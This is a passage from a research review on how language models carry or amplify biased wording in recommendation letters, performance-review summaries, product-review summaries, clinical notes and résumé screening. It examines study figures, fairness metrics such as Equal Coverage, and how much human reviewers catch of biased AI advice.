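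### The missing test of letters and reviews

The obvious experiment for letters of reference and performance reviews is to have a model score the same text with agentic, communal or doubt-raising wording, but no sound published test of this appears to exist. The closest test concerns what candidates say about themselves.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote answers to 100 interview questions in a confident version and a hedged one, which added phrases such as "I think" and "it seems" to the same content. Seven models rated ten answers per interview on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model preferred the confident version. The abstract describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but these averages make them about 20% lower. (The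 confident ratings are about 25.5% higher than the hedged ones, which is probably where the figure comes from.)

Kharchenko and colleagues treat this as a gender bias because women hedge more. But the difference they cite is small: in interviews, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.32. If the penalty is proportional to the amount of hedging, and the hedged answers in the test contained hedges at about the same rate as the women's interviews, it would lower men's scores almost as much as women's, with a gap of about 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

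Applying the result to recommendation letters would also be risky, because the hedging in a letter is the writer's. If a model lowers a candidate's score for saying "I think" in an answer, the score may reflect the candidate's confidence. When a professor writes "I think she would make a good surgeon", the phrase reflects the professor's certainty, or just politeness.

Human readers respond to doubt in letters. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of color, cites research in which one doubt-raiser in an otherwise positive letter lowered readers' ratings of the candidate's competence. An example was "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid". Bohren and colleagues found that hiring managers rated a woman lower when they read a letter that a model had written for a woman. Models trained on human writing may well react similarly, but nobody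 seems to have measured how strongly.

A clean test would be harder to build than the clinical one. "Insists" and "reports" can describe the same event, but "built the team" and "is a pleasure to work with" describe different achievements, so a model can score the first higher for a management job without misreading anything. Removing a doubt-raiser also changes the content. The best swaps would be small changes that leave every claim in place. For example, a researcher could change "modest, but knowledgeable" in the cardiology letters to "modest and knowledgeable" and see whether the score changes.

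### Decisions are easier to count than summaries

The treatment, triage, recruitment and interview experiments all end in a score or a choice, partly because these are easy to compare. If a model picks ketorolac for one note and hydromorphone for the other, the difference is clear without interpretation. Two summaries of those notes would differ in many small ways, and a researcher would have to decide which ones matter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined the pairs of résumé summaries with the largest measured gaps in agentic and subjective language, and even there the differences were often subtle.

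A few experiments do collect text written by models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models review scientific papers that the researchers have rewritten in different styles, and each review lists strengths and weaknesses and gives a rating from 1 to 10. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares what models write when users phrase their requests differently. Requests with features more common in women's language, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"), received shorter, less formal and less sophisticated answers. This shows that wording can affect the style of a model's text as well as its choices, but the requests did not describe anybody else.

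A similar test for clinical summaries would be simple to run. A researcher would have a model summarize both versions of the sickle cell note, edited so that their facts match, and count the doubting phrases that appear in each summary. A second model, or a doctor, would then choose a treatment from the summary alone. If the summarizer wrote "still has 10/10 pain" for both, the next reader would treat the two patients alike, and the effect that Huang and colleagues measured would disappear. If it kept "insists" but left out the bus stop three blocks away and the missed refill, the effect could be larger than in the full note. The models that Huang and colleagues tested made decisions directly from the full note, so the results are compatible with either outcome.

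## When many reviews become one summary

Promotion committees, university departments and online shops often have many short opinions to read rather than one long document. A model that merges them shortens each one, and shortening can amplify a slant even when there is only one text. The model also divides the space in the summary among the opinions, and some get none.

Suppose ten colleagues review an engineer who is up for promotion. Six write that she meets her deadlines and four that she trains new staff well (two mention both). The other two write only that she is abrasive. A model could merge these reviews in at least three ways:

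| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Criticism omitted | "She meets her deadlines and trains new staff well." |
| No count | "Colleagues say she meets her deadlines and trains new staff well, but they find her abrasive." |
| Count kept | "Six of ten colleagues say she meets her deadlines and four that she trains new staff well. Two call her abrasive." |

The version without a count attributes two people's opinion to "colleagues", so a promotion committee would probably assume that her team agrees about her manner. If the two critics would not have called a man "abrasive" for the same behavior, the plural noun alone amplifies their bias.

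With the count, the committee can see that most of her colleagues did not raise the matter, and it can ask what happened with the two who did. But the count doesn't show whether the other eight were content or just polite, or whether the two critics were describing the same meeting. In a team of ten, it may also let her guess who the critics were. Keeping the count prevents amplified bias but not inherited bias, because the summary still repeats "abrasive".

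AI summaries may give more weight to points that reviewers make in the same words than to points they phrase differently. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries overrepresent fake reviews because the summaries favor recurring themes and fake reviews resemble one another. Something similar could happen with sincere reviews. If the six colleagues who praise her punctuality all phrase it differently, while both critics write "abrasive", a summary could overrepresent the criticism because its wording is repeated most.

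### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Proportional representation, an older standard for merging texts fairly, requires the mix of opinions in a summary to match the mix in its source. Two of the engineer's ten reviews are critical, so criticism should make up 20% of her summary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that this standard ignores repetition. The eight favorable reviews make only two separate points. A summary with one critical point would need four favorable ones to keep criticism at 20%, so it would have to repeat itself.

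Li and colleagues instead measure how much of the summary each review supports. A program splits the summary $S$ into simple statements. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, then gives the probability $q_{ij}$ that review $i$ implies statement $j$. The coverage of review $i$, written $p_i$, is the average of these probabilities over all $m$ statements:

$$p_i = \frac{q_{i1} + q_{i2} + \dots + q_{im}}{m}$$

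Equal Coverage compares this average between groups of reviews, such as favorable and critical ones:

$$EC(D,S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\bar{p} - \bar{p}_k\right|$$

Here $D$ is the set of reviews, $K$ is the number of groups, $\bar{p}$ is the average coverage of all the reviews, and $\bar{p}_k$ is the average for group $k$. A score of 0 means the summary covers every group equally well, and a higher score means a less fair summary.

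The version without a count contains three statements. The figures below assume that the entailment model makes no mistakes. Six of the eight favorable reviews imply the statement about deadlines, four imply the one about training and none implies the one about her manner. Their average coverage is therefore (6/8 + 4/8 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. The two critical reviews imply only the statement about her manner, so their coverage is 0.33. The average for all ten reviews is 0.40, and Equal Coverage is 0.04. If the summary leaves out "abrasive", coverage is 0.63 for the favorable reviews and 0 for the critical ones, and Equal Coverage rises to 0.31.

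Equal Coverage can therefore detect when a summary omits a minority view, but not when it omits how many reviewers held that view. The formula compares each statement with one review at a time, and no single review shows whether "two of ten" is correct. A strict entailment model might classify "two colleagues call her abrasive" as unsupported because one review does not imply it, and the summary with the count would then score worse. Li and colleagues justify their approach partly by noting that models can write "most" or "a few", but their measure does not test whether such words are accurate.

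Coverage Parity applies to a whole collection of summaries, $G$:

$$CP(G) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\mathbb{E}(C_k)\right|$$

For each review, a researcher subtracts the average coverage in its set from the review's own coverage. $C_k$ contains these differences for every review in group $k$ across the collection, and $\mathbb{E}(C_k)$ is their mean. A model that gives critics too much weight in half its summaries and too little in the other half scores close to 0, because the errors cancel. A model that always gives them too much scores higher. The sign of the mean shows which group benefits, but the formula then removes it.

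Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with proportional representation by asking people to judge 25 product-review summaries on which the two measures disagreed. The judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. The paper reports this difference as significant, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten if neither measure were better.

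They also scored thirteen models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. On average, all thirteen gave negative Amazon reviews too much weight. But when most reviews were positive, as with the engineer, five of the six models examined gave the negative ones too little weight, and the sixth, GPT-3.5, gave them too much. So in 2024 the choice of model could affect whether a summary gave two critics in ten too little weight or too much.

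### A thousand opinions on tariffs

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize opinions on public questions. Its main test of how they handle minority views used two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from that of most people in the country. Every model then summarized all 1,000 opinions.

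A small model, not people, scored from 0 to 1 how well these summaries represented each opinion. The researchers had trained it on 4,500 human judgments of other summaries, which they had collected earlier. Its scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.48, which is moderate but well above the correlation for the best general-purpose model they tried.

All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else, on both questions. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall averages.

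The researchers also had a program pick out opinions that were unusual in content, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Random groups of the same sizes had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many people who felt they were in the minority had hesitantly expressed fairly ordinary opinions, such as that more data was needed. The study suggests that summaries overlook these opinions because the opinions are less clear. Alternatively, the scoring model may give vague opinions low marks whatever the summary contains, and the random groups cannot rule this out.

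Some of this loss may not be a fault. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of a thousand opinions can reasonably leave that out. But in a set of ten reviews, one unusual opinion is a tenth of the evidence. If only one colleague had seen the engineer cover up a safety problem, that colleague's account would matter more than six remarks about deadlines.

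### From "neutral" to "positive"

A summary can also include an opinion but change its tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Each summary covered a single review, so the test shows what can happen to one opinion before a model merges it with others. GPT-4o-mini labeled each review and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the framing counted as changed if the two labels differed.

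Three of the models changed the framing of 14.5% to 16% of the reviews, and the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3, changed 34.5%. The most common change was from positive to neutral. About 4% of summaries were positive when the review had been neutral or negative, and complete reversals were even rarer.

Some of these changes are probably labeling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary of that review were independent, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even when the summary was perfect, which is close to the rate observed for three of the models. But a review that is hard to label probably has a summary that is hard to label in the same way, so labeling errors should cause fewer disagreements than that. The study had no control, such as human-written summaries, to show how many fewer.

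The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models, which did worse than most of the older ones. According to the paper's peer-review record, Gemma 3 changed the framing of product reviews 26.5% of the time and Qwen3 27.8%. On news interviews, both did so more than 40% of the time. Adding them raised the average across all models and both kinds of text from 21.86% to 26.42%. The first version describes the product reviews as a random sample, but the record shows that the researchers told peer reviewers they had used the 1,000 longest ones that fit the models' limits. Long reviews tend to mix praise and complaints, so the rates may not apply to typical short ones.

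The published version also includes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* After reading a summary, they said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% after reading the original, and they were willing to pay about 4.5% more. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a summary that calls a headlamp bright, versatile and perfect for camping but omits the stiff headband, the fiddly charging port and the two stars the reviewer took off.

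The university's article opens with the statement that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary. The figure is a difference of 32 percentage points, and it comes only from cases the researchers chose because the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In the first version of the study, that happened to about 4% of reviews. If each such change adds 32 points, the average effect across all summaries is a little over one point. The more common change, from positive to neutral, presumably makes customers less likely to buy.

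The experiment does show that people act on a changed tone when they cannot see the original. A committee reading a summary of ten reviews is in the same position, though its members may be more careful than someone choosing a headset. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports the researchers' concern that changes in framing could affect how people are perceived, for instance in school admissions, but they did not test this.

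### Making the model count

One simple remedy is to prompt the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) call this a frequency-framed prompt in *REFER*. They took the idea from the finding in psychology that people reason better about "8 out of 10" than about "80%".

They tested it on five models, using 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided, and the rest were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. The main measures were versions of proportional representation, so they share its problem with repetition.

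On its own, the new prompt did not help with reviews. On the uneven sets, every model did slightly worse with it on one of the main measures, which tracks whether a model treats one side less fairly than the other. The prompt worked better when combined with another instruction, such as "be fair with your output" or "let's think step by step". Four of the five models then improved by roughly 5% to 9% on the uneven sets, with little or no gain on the even ones. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly got worse.

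Given eight reviews of a water filter, the larger Llama model began its summary, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." The smaller one gave no count and wrote that the product had "mixed reviews". A reader cannot tell from "mixed" whether the split was four to four or seven to one.

The fairest summaries came from a prompt that gave the model the correct numbers. An online shop can often do this, because its customers leave star ratings. An employer could use a text search to count how many of ten colleagues wrote "abrasive", though it would take more work to find those who wrote "rubs people the wrong way".

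Fairness prompts can also make a summary worse in other respects. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) tested an earlier prompt based on the distribution of opinions. It improved coverage, but for two of three models an AI judge usually preferred the original summaries for fluency, relevance and accuracy. They instead trained the models on pairs of summaries, one with fairer coverage than the other. For Llama 3.1, this cut the average Coverage Parity score from 0.013 to 0.005 without an apparent loss of quality. However, an employer who buys a finished summarizer usually can't retrain it.

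*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to weigh opinions instead of leaving this to the model that writes the summary. For film reviews, one model records what each critic thought of aspects such as the plot, script and acting. The formula then finds the combination of judgments that differs least from the critics' views overall, and a second model only puts the result into words. An AI judge rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on how accurately they reflected how common each opinion was. The smallest Llama model scored 1.3 when it merged the reviews itself, partly because many of those summaries were incomplete or broken, and 6.6 with the formula. GPT-5 and the larger Qwen model did well without the formula.

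The method might still fail the engineer. Only two of her colleagues mention her manner, and both dislike it. If the formula treats the other eight colleagues' silence as no disagreement, the judgment that best fits the reviews is that her manner is bad. The second model would then present this as a finding, unless the formula's output also showed that those eight had not commented.

### Products are not colleagues

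These studies concern sentiment, political stance or minority opinion, not coded language about people. They used product and film reviews, news, tweets and opinions on public questions. None combined colleagues' reviews of an employee or students' evaluations of a teacher. Their results make it plausible that a workplace summarizer would lose minority views and the number of reviewers who made each point, but they do not show how often this would happen or whether it would happen more to women than to men.

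The measures would also miss changes of wording that matter a great deal when the summary describes a person. "Blunt" and "abrasive" are both negative, so replacing one with the other would not change a summary's framing label. It might barely change the coverage score either, if the entailment model treated the two words as near-synonyms. Sentiment labels work reasonably well for a headlamp, because the buyer mainly wants to know whether people liked it. They are less useful for a performance review. "Helpful" is positive, but at the company Correll's team studied, being called helpful did not earn anyone the top rating.

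Coverage Parity could also hide a difference by gender if an employer calculated it for the whole staff together. Suppose the summaries of women's reviews cover critical colleagues 0.1 more than the average reviewer, and the summaries of men's reviews cover them 0.1 less. If women and men received equal numbers of critical reviews, the mean for critics would be 0, and critics would appear to get their share of coverage. Equal Coverage would show that the individual summaries were uneven, but not in which direction. To find the difference, the employer would have to calculate the mean for critics separately for women and men and keep its sign.

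## Real records, tools in use and the people who check them

Experiments with invented patients and edited notes can show that a model responds to a slant. Researchers need real records and studies of the people who review AI output to learn how often this happens once a hospital starts using a tool, and whether the doctor who signs the note catches it.

### 107 models on 35 clinical tasks

The widest test on real records is in a preprint that Yang, Gu and colleagues posted on the medical site medRxiv in August 2026. (This is not the Yang team that compared gender swaps with paraphrases.) They ran 107 language models on 35 tasks built from real clinical data, for a total of 3,745 model-task pairs, and used a program validated by psychiatrists to search the models' writing for judgmental or stereotyping terms. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning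 Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), a summary of the preprint on a company blog, reports that 84.06% of the pairs contained such terms and that the "stigma rate" ranged from 0% to 33.33%.

The 84% is probably less serious than it sounds, because average rates were only about 2%. Yesil Science gives no formula for these rates, but the most natural reading is that each is the share of a model's responses on a task that the program flagged. At a rate of 2%, a task with 100 cases has an 87% chance of at least one flagged response. With enough cases per task, almost every model-task pair would contain a stigmatizing term, even if the model rarely used one.

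The model amplified the bias in the original notes in 19.76% of the pairs (740). Yesil Science also doesn't define amplification, and the meaning of this figure depends on the definition. If a pair counted whenever flagged terms were more frequent in the model's text than in the notes, a model that used such terms at the same average rate as the notes would exceed them by chance in up to half of the pairs. In that case, 20% would suggest that models usually used these terms less often than the notes did. But if a pair counted only when the increase was statistically significant, chance would produce a few percent at most, and 20% would be a lot. Yesil Science concludes that AI multiplies human flaws, which is too strong when four pairs in five showed no amplification. The figure also doesn't show whether the gap between groups of patients grew, because it concerns only the amount of stigmatizing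 language.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, had a higher stigma rate than other models, 2.35% against 1.70%. Open-source models averaged 1.97% and proprietary ones 1.60%, while models built for medicine (1.80%) did not do significantly better than general ones (2.00%). The higher rate for reasoning models may only reflect length, although Yesil Science calls it a paradox. If the rate counts responses that contain a flagged word, a model that writes ten times as much has far more chances to use one. Reasoning about a note can also involve repeating a stigmatizing term in order to dispute it, as in "the note calls him noncompliant, but he had no way to get to the pharmacy."

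The program searched the models' reasoning steps, but a doctor usually reads only the finished answer. If a model writes "possibly drug-seeking" in its reasoning and then produces the summary "pain 10/10 after morphine", the suspicion doesn't appear in the chart. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning exposed substantially more stigma than multiple-choice tests did. A stigma rate measured in reasoning may therefore be higher than the rate in the answers people read. Reasoning can also show less bias than the decision, as in *Disparity Laundering*, where none of the models' explanations mentioned race.

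Yesil Science also reports a correlation of −0.304 between stigma rate and accuracy, and infers that biased language makes a model's clinical reasoning worse. That correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation, and other explanations would fit it equally well. Weaker models may make more mistakes and also copy more of the notes' wording. Notes about addiction may be harder to interpret and also contain more stigmatizing terms. Prompting reduced stigma rates by up to 92% without harming accuracy. If the wording had caused the errors, one would expect accuracy to improve, but Yesil Science does not report that it did.

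### What clinicians change in an AI draft

At the University of California, Irvine, outpatient clinics piloted two commercial tools that listen to an appointment and draft parts of the note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 drafted note sections from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the versions that clinicians finalized. A program searched both versions for 251 terms listed as stigmatizing, some of which, such as "control", are usually harmless. It found at least one term in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions.

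Because each final section has its own draft, the researchers could count how many sections changed in each direction:

| | Term in final version | No term in final version |
|---|---|---|
| Term in draft | 11,836 | 2,371 |
| No term in draft | 4,074 | 48,016 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 6,445 sections where the two versions differ. If clinicians were as likely to clear a section of such terms as to put one into a clean section, about half of the 6,445 would fall on each side. The test statistic is

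$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(4074-2371)^2}{4074+2371} \approx 450$$

Here $b$ is the number of sections with a term only in the final version, and $c$ is the number with a term only in the draft. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the test assumes that the sections are independent, and one clinician may have edited hundreds of them. A few doctors who often use "apparently" could account for much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues plan to look at individual clinicians in later work.

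The result also applies only to drafts that clinicians used. The researchers began with 98,331 pairs and dropped 32,034 because the final section was empty. Clinicians could choose which sections to insert, so they may have rejected some of the dropped drafts. If terms were as common in the dropped drafts as in the others, about 6,900 of the dropped drafts contained at least one, and counting those as removals would reverse the result. Excluding the empty sections is still reasonable, because an empty section does not show that anyone objected to the wording.

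Overall, clinicians removed 4,014 mentions of the listed terms and added 7,253. The change in individual words is more informative than the totals:

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in final versions |
|---|---|---|
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | fewer than 40 | 1,148 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| uncontrolled | 577 | 883 |
| refused | fewer than 40 | 167 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
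| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |

"States" and "apparently" make up about three quarters of the net increase. Both can mark a claim as something the writer has not confirmed. A doctor who changes "took his insulin" to "states he took his insulin" may be casting doubt on the patient, or may be correcting a draft that presented the patient's word as fact. This study counts the edit as stigmatizing language, but the earlier study of hedging in AI drafts might count it as restored uncertainty.

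Some of the other additions are harder to defend. "Refused" became much more common, and clinicians added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" (a patient who gives a poor account of their own illness) 11 times. But these are very small numbers among 66,297 sections.

Zhou and colleagues did not examine the conversations behind the drafts, so they cannot tell whether the tools inherited bias from those conversations or introduced it. If a draft describes a man as "reluctant" to start insulin, he or the doctor may have said the word, or the tool may have introduced it. The tool may also have misheard the conversation. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of such tools that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, about a fifth of which carried over into the note.

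The clinicians' edits are ambiguous for the same reason. A doctor who adds "refused" may be introducing prejudice or recording a real refusal that the tool left out. The study also did not compare patients by race or sex, so it cannot show whether the edits affected some groups more than others. Without notes that the same clinicians wrote from scratch, nobody can tell whether starting from a draft led to more or less stigmatizing language.

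The clinicians' review was a weak filter. Of the 14,207 draft sections that contained a listed term, clinicians removed a term from only 23%. Many of the terms they left were harmless, so the other 77% cannot all be counted as missed bias. Still, a hospital cannot assume that someone has checked the wording of a signed note.

### Deciding with biased advice

Employers often rely on human review too. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested how well such review works when the AI's advice is biased.

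For the experiment, run from the University of Washington, the researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online. These participants screened candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, in 1,526 usable trials. Each trial showed five résumés. Two belonged to white men and two to men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four candidates were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

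The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice favored white candidates about as often as real models had in the team's tests, or favored the others equally often. Severely biased advice recommended only one group. These are the estimated results for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
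|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 9% |

Without advice, participants favored neither group. When the AI's advice was moderately biased, favoring white candidates in about 74% of cases, participants favored them in 75%. They resisted severe bias slightly but still followed it about nine times in ten.

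The experiment shows that human review does little to filter bias when the candidates are equally good. Someone with no reason to prefer any of four applicants may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie, but the employer would still end up with a biased shortlist because the ties would all break the same way. The experiment is less informative about plainly wrong advice. Following the AI never meant passing over a better candidate, so the results do not show that people would reject a stronger Black candidate because software preferred a weaker white one. The participants were also not filling real jobs, though their hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis.

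Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still moved a long way toward them in some conditions. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched racial stereotypes about the job, but by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. This analysis was also exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI after making their choices.

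The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. The article suggests that companies could use such tests in training, but the evidence for this is thin. Although the effect of task order varied with the status of the job, none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, and Wilson and colleagues describe the 13% drop as a trend.

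A summary could influence people less than a recommendation, because it does not tell them whom to choose. But it could influence them more if they read nothing else. Wilson's participants had every résumé in front of them, while a doctor at a shift change may read only the summary.

Earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias, and research on courts suggests less deference than the hiring experiment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. In another study, judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. The 7% may be low partly because participants had already reached an answer and would have had to give it up, whereas Wilson's participants saw the advice alongside the résumés.

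Overriding the software is not necessarily fairer than following it. *Man and machine* also describes a study of sentencing in which race helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black convicts received longer sentences. So a hospital or court that counts how often people overrule its software learns whether they are paying attention, but not whether they are removing the software's bias or adding their own.

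The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI.

In the sickle cell case, the second doctor could accept "drug-seeking behavior noted" without doing any extra work, but to correct it, the doctor would have to suspect the phrase, find the trainee's note and read it.

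### Software that reads residency applications

Residency programs can now use AI to screen the kind of letters that Rana and colleagues studied. In July 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) began giving every program on its application service free access to Cortex, a screening tool from the company Thalamus. The AAMC had earlier described a pilot in orthopedic surgery, urology, and physical medicine and rehabilitation. Thalamus' *Cortex Application Screening* advertises that the tool analyzes transcripts, letters of recommendation and other documents. It also advertises that programs can hide selected data to reduce bias, although hiding a name does not change how a letter describes the applicant.

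AAMC says that Cortex cuts screening time by an average of 50% and has helped programs review more than 3 million applications since 2020. Access is free, but not every program uses it. *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, from the admissions-advice site GradPilot, gives an unofficial figure of roughly 1,500 programs, or about 30%, using it in the first cycle. It also says that Cortex assists human reviewers and that the application service does not use AI to reject anyone.

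The known problems with Cortex concern grades. In *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization*, Thalamus acknowledges that its checks found many transcripts that Cortex had read with low accuracy, generally because it had trouble turning the source documents into text. Thalamus says it withheld those grades and told users to look at the original transcript.

An applicant can prove that a grade is wrong by pointing to the transcript, but proving that software has undervalued a letter is much harder because there is no official interpretation of "a pleasure to work with". If a tool gave such praise less prominence than "built the research program", each applicant would see only their own result, so someone would have to compare many applicants to find the pattern.

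Published research on these tools has rarely made that comparison. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation*, Sumner, Howell and colleagues reviewed the studies available up to September 2023 and found 12. Nine mentioned bias, but only three examined it by taking demographic factors into account. Those three used software to analyze the letters for bias among their writers. The other nine of the 12 built models to predict interview invitations, rankings or similar outcomes, and none tested its predictions for bias.

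This is a serious gap because most of these models learn from past selections. One model in the review scored 0.95 on a common measure of accuracy for predicting interview invitations, which means it would rank a randomly chosen invited applicant above a randomly chosen uninvited one 95% of the time. But the invitations were the program's own choices. If the people who made them had been harder on one group, a model that reproduced those choices perfectly would be too, and it would still get a perfect score. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* also warns about training on historical selections and recommends human oversight. The hiring experiment suggests that oversight is insufficient unless the overseers see the applications before the model's advice, and even this needs testing.

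There is still a reasonable case for using the software, because programs often don't read every application carefully without it. Sumner and colleagues report that programs reject between 30% and 65% of applications, depending on the specialty, before a full review. Many use simple cutoffs based on scores or other measures. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, another review, reports that one AI tool found 20 candidates whom earlier screening had overlooked. A somewhat biased model could be fairer than the cutoff it replaces. To find out, a program would have to run both on the same applications and compare who gets through.

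Sumner's review is too old to cover most chatbot-based tools. Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation*, describe a ChatGPT-powered tool that evaluates letters for obstetrics and gynecology applicants. They argue for it partly on the grounds of consistency, since human readers often disagree about the same letter. Consistency would help an applicant whose letter would otherwise have reached a harsh reader, but it would not correct bias in the letter itself. A consistent tool could also repeat the same mistake for every applicant whose professor wrote in the same style.

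### What hospital pilots measure

Hospitals have mostly tested AI-written notes for time saved and errors made. Zhou and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which clinicians felt less exhausted, and a study in which they completed 9.3% more records on the same day and did about 30% less work after hours. In another trial, reviewers said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Zhou and colleagues say the literature doesn't address whether these tools write notes faithfully and neutrally. Their own study begins to address this, but it measures the amount of stigmatizing language, not whether some patients receive more of it.

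*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) sets out a way to rate AI medical summaries on invented content and clinical safety. A hospital that already collects such ratings could also use them to look for bias, by adding the patient's race and sex to each one and comparing error rates between groups. This would show, for example, whether summaries leave out women's illnesses more often than men's, as Gemma's did with the London care records. It would still miss bias inherited from the records, since a summary that repeats the word "insists" from a patient's record has not made an error.

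Small pilots are unlikely to detect even a substantial gap. Suppose a tool leaves out an important illness in 3% of men's summaries and 5% of women's. A hospital would need to check about 1,500 summaries for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The study in which clinicians compared AI and human summaries had 70 cases. The set of records from Irvine would be large enough, but someone would first have to link them to the patients' sex and race, and to what was said in the room.

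## Detecting coded language and proxy terms

Studies large enough to compare groups of patients usually rely on software to find slanted wording, so the software's mistakes affect the results. The Zhou and Himmelstein teams, for example, both used software to search tens of thousands of clinical texts for listed terms.

### Word lists

The simplest detector counts matches against a lexicon, a fixed list of suspect words, and uses the count as its measure of bias. This method is fast. When Sethi and colleagues timed several detectors, keyword search took less than a thousandth of a second per note, while a fine-tuned language model took almost five seconds. Keyword search is also easy to check, because anyone who doubts a flag can look up the word that triggered it.

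A lexicon matches a word's spelling regardless of its meaning in context. In the AI drafts that Zhou and colleagues searched, "control" accounted for 35% of the 19,877 matches and "believes" for another 17%. "Poor control of his diabetes" may imply that the patient is at fault, but "blood pressure control" and "birth control" are ordinary medical phrases. If nine in ten uses of "control" were harmless, the word would produce about 6,200 false matches, nearly a third of all matches. It could also create a false gap between groups, because patients with high blood pressure would collect more matches than other patients even if doctors wrote about both groups with equal respect.

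*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often listed words are neutral in context. The list had 55 terms that clinical experts had rated as stigmatizing or "privileging" (flattering). Clinicians labeled 1,015 passages containing these terms from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York, and 275 from MIMIC, a research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They judged 54% of the New York passages neutral and 19% stigmatizing, compared with 60% and 27% of the Boston passages. For example, one note used "difficult" to describe the delivery of a baby, while another used it in the phrase "difficult historian." The Boston percentages describe the listed terms better than they describe the results of a typical search, because the researchers took five passages for each term, so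 rare words counted as much as common ones.

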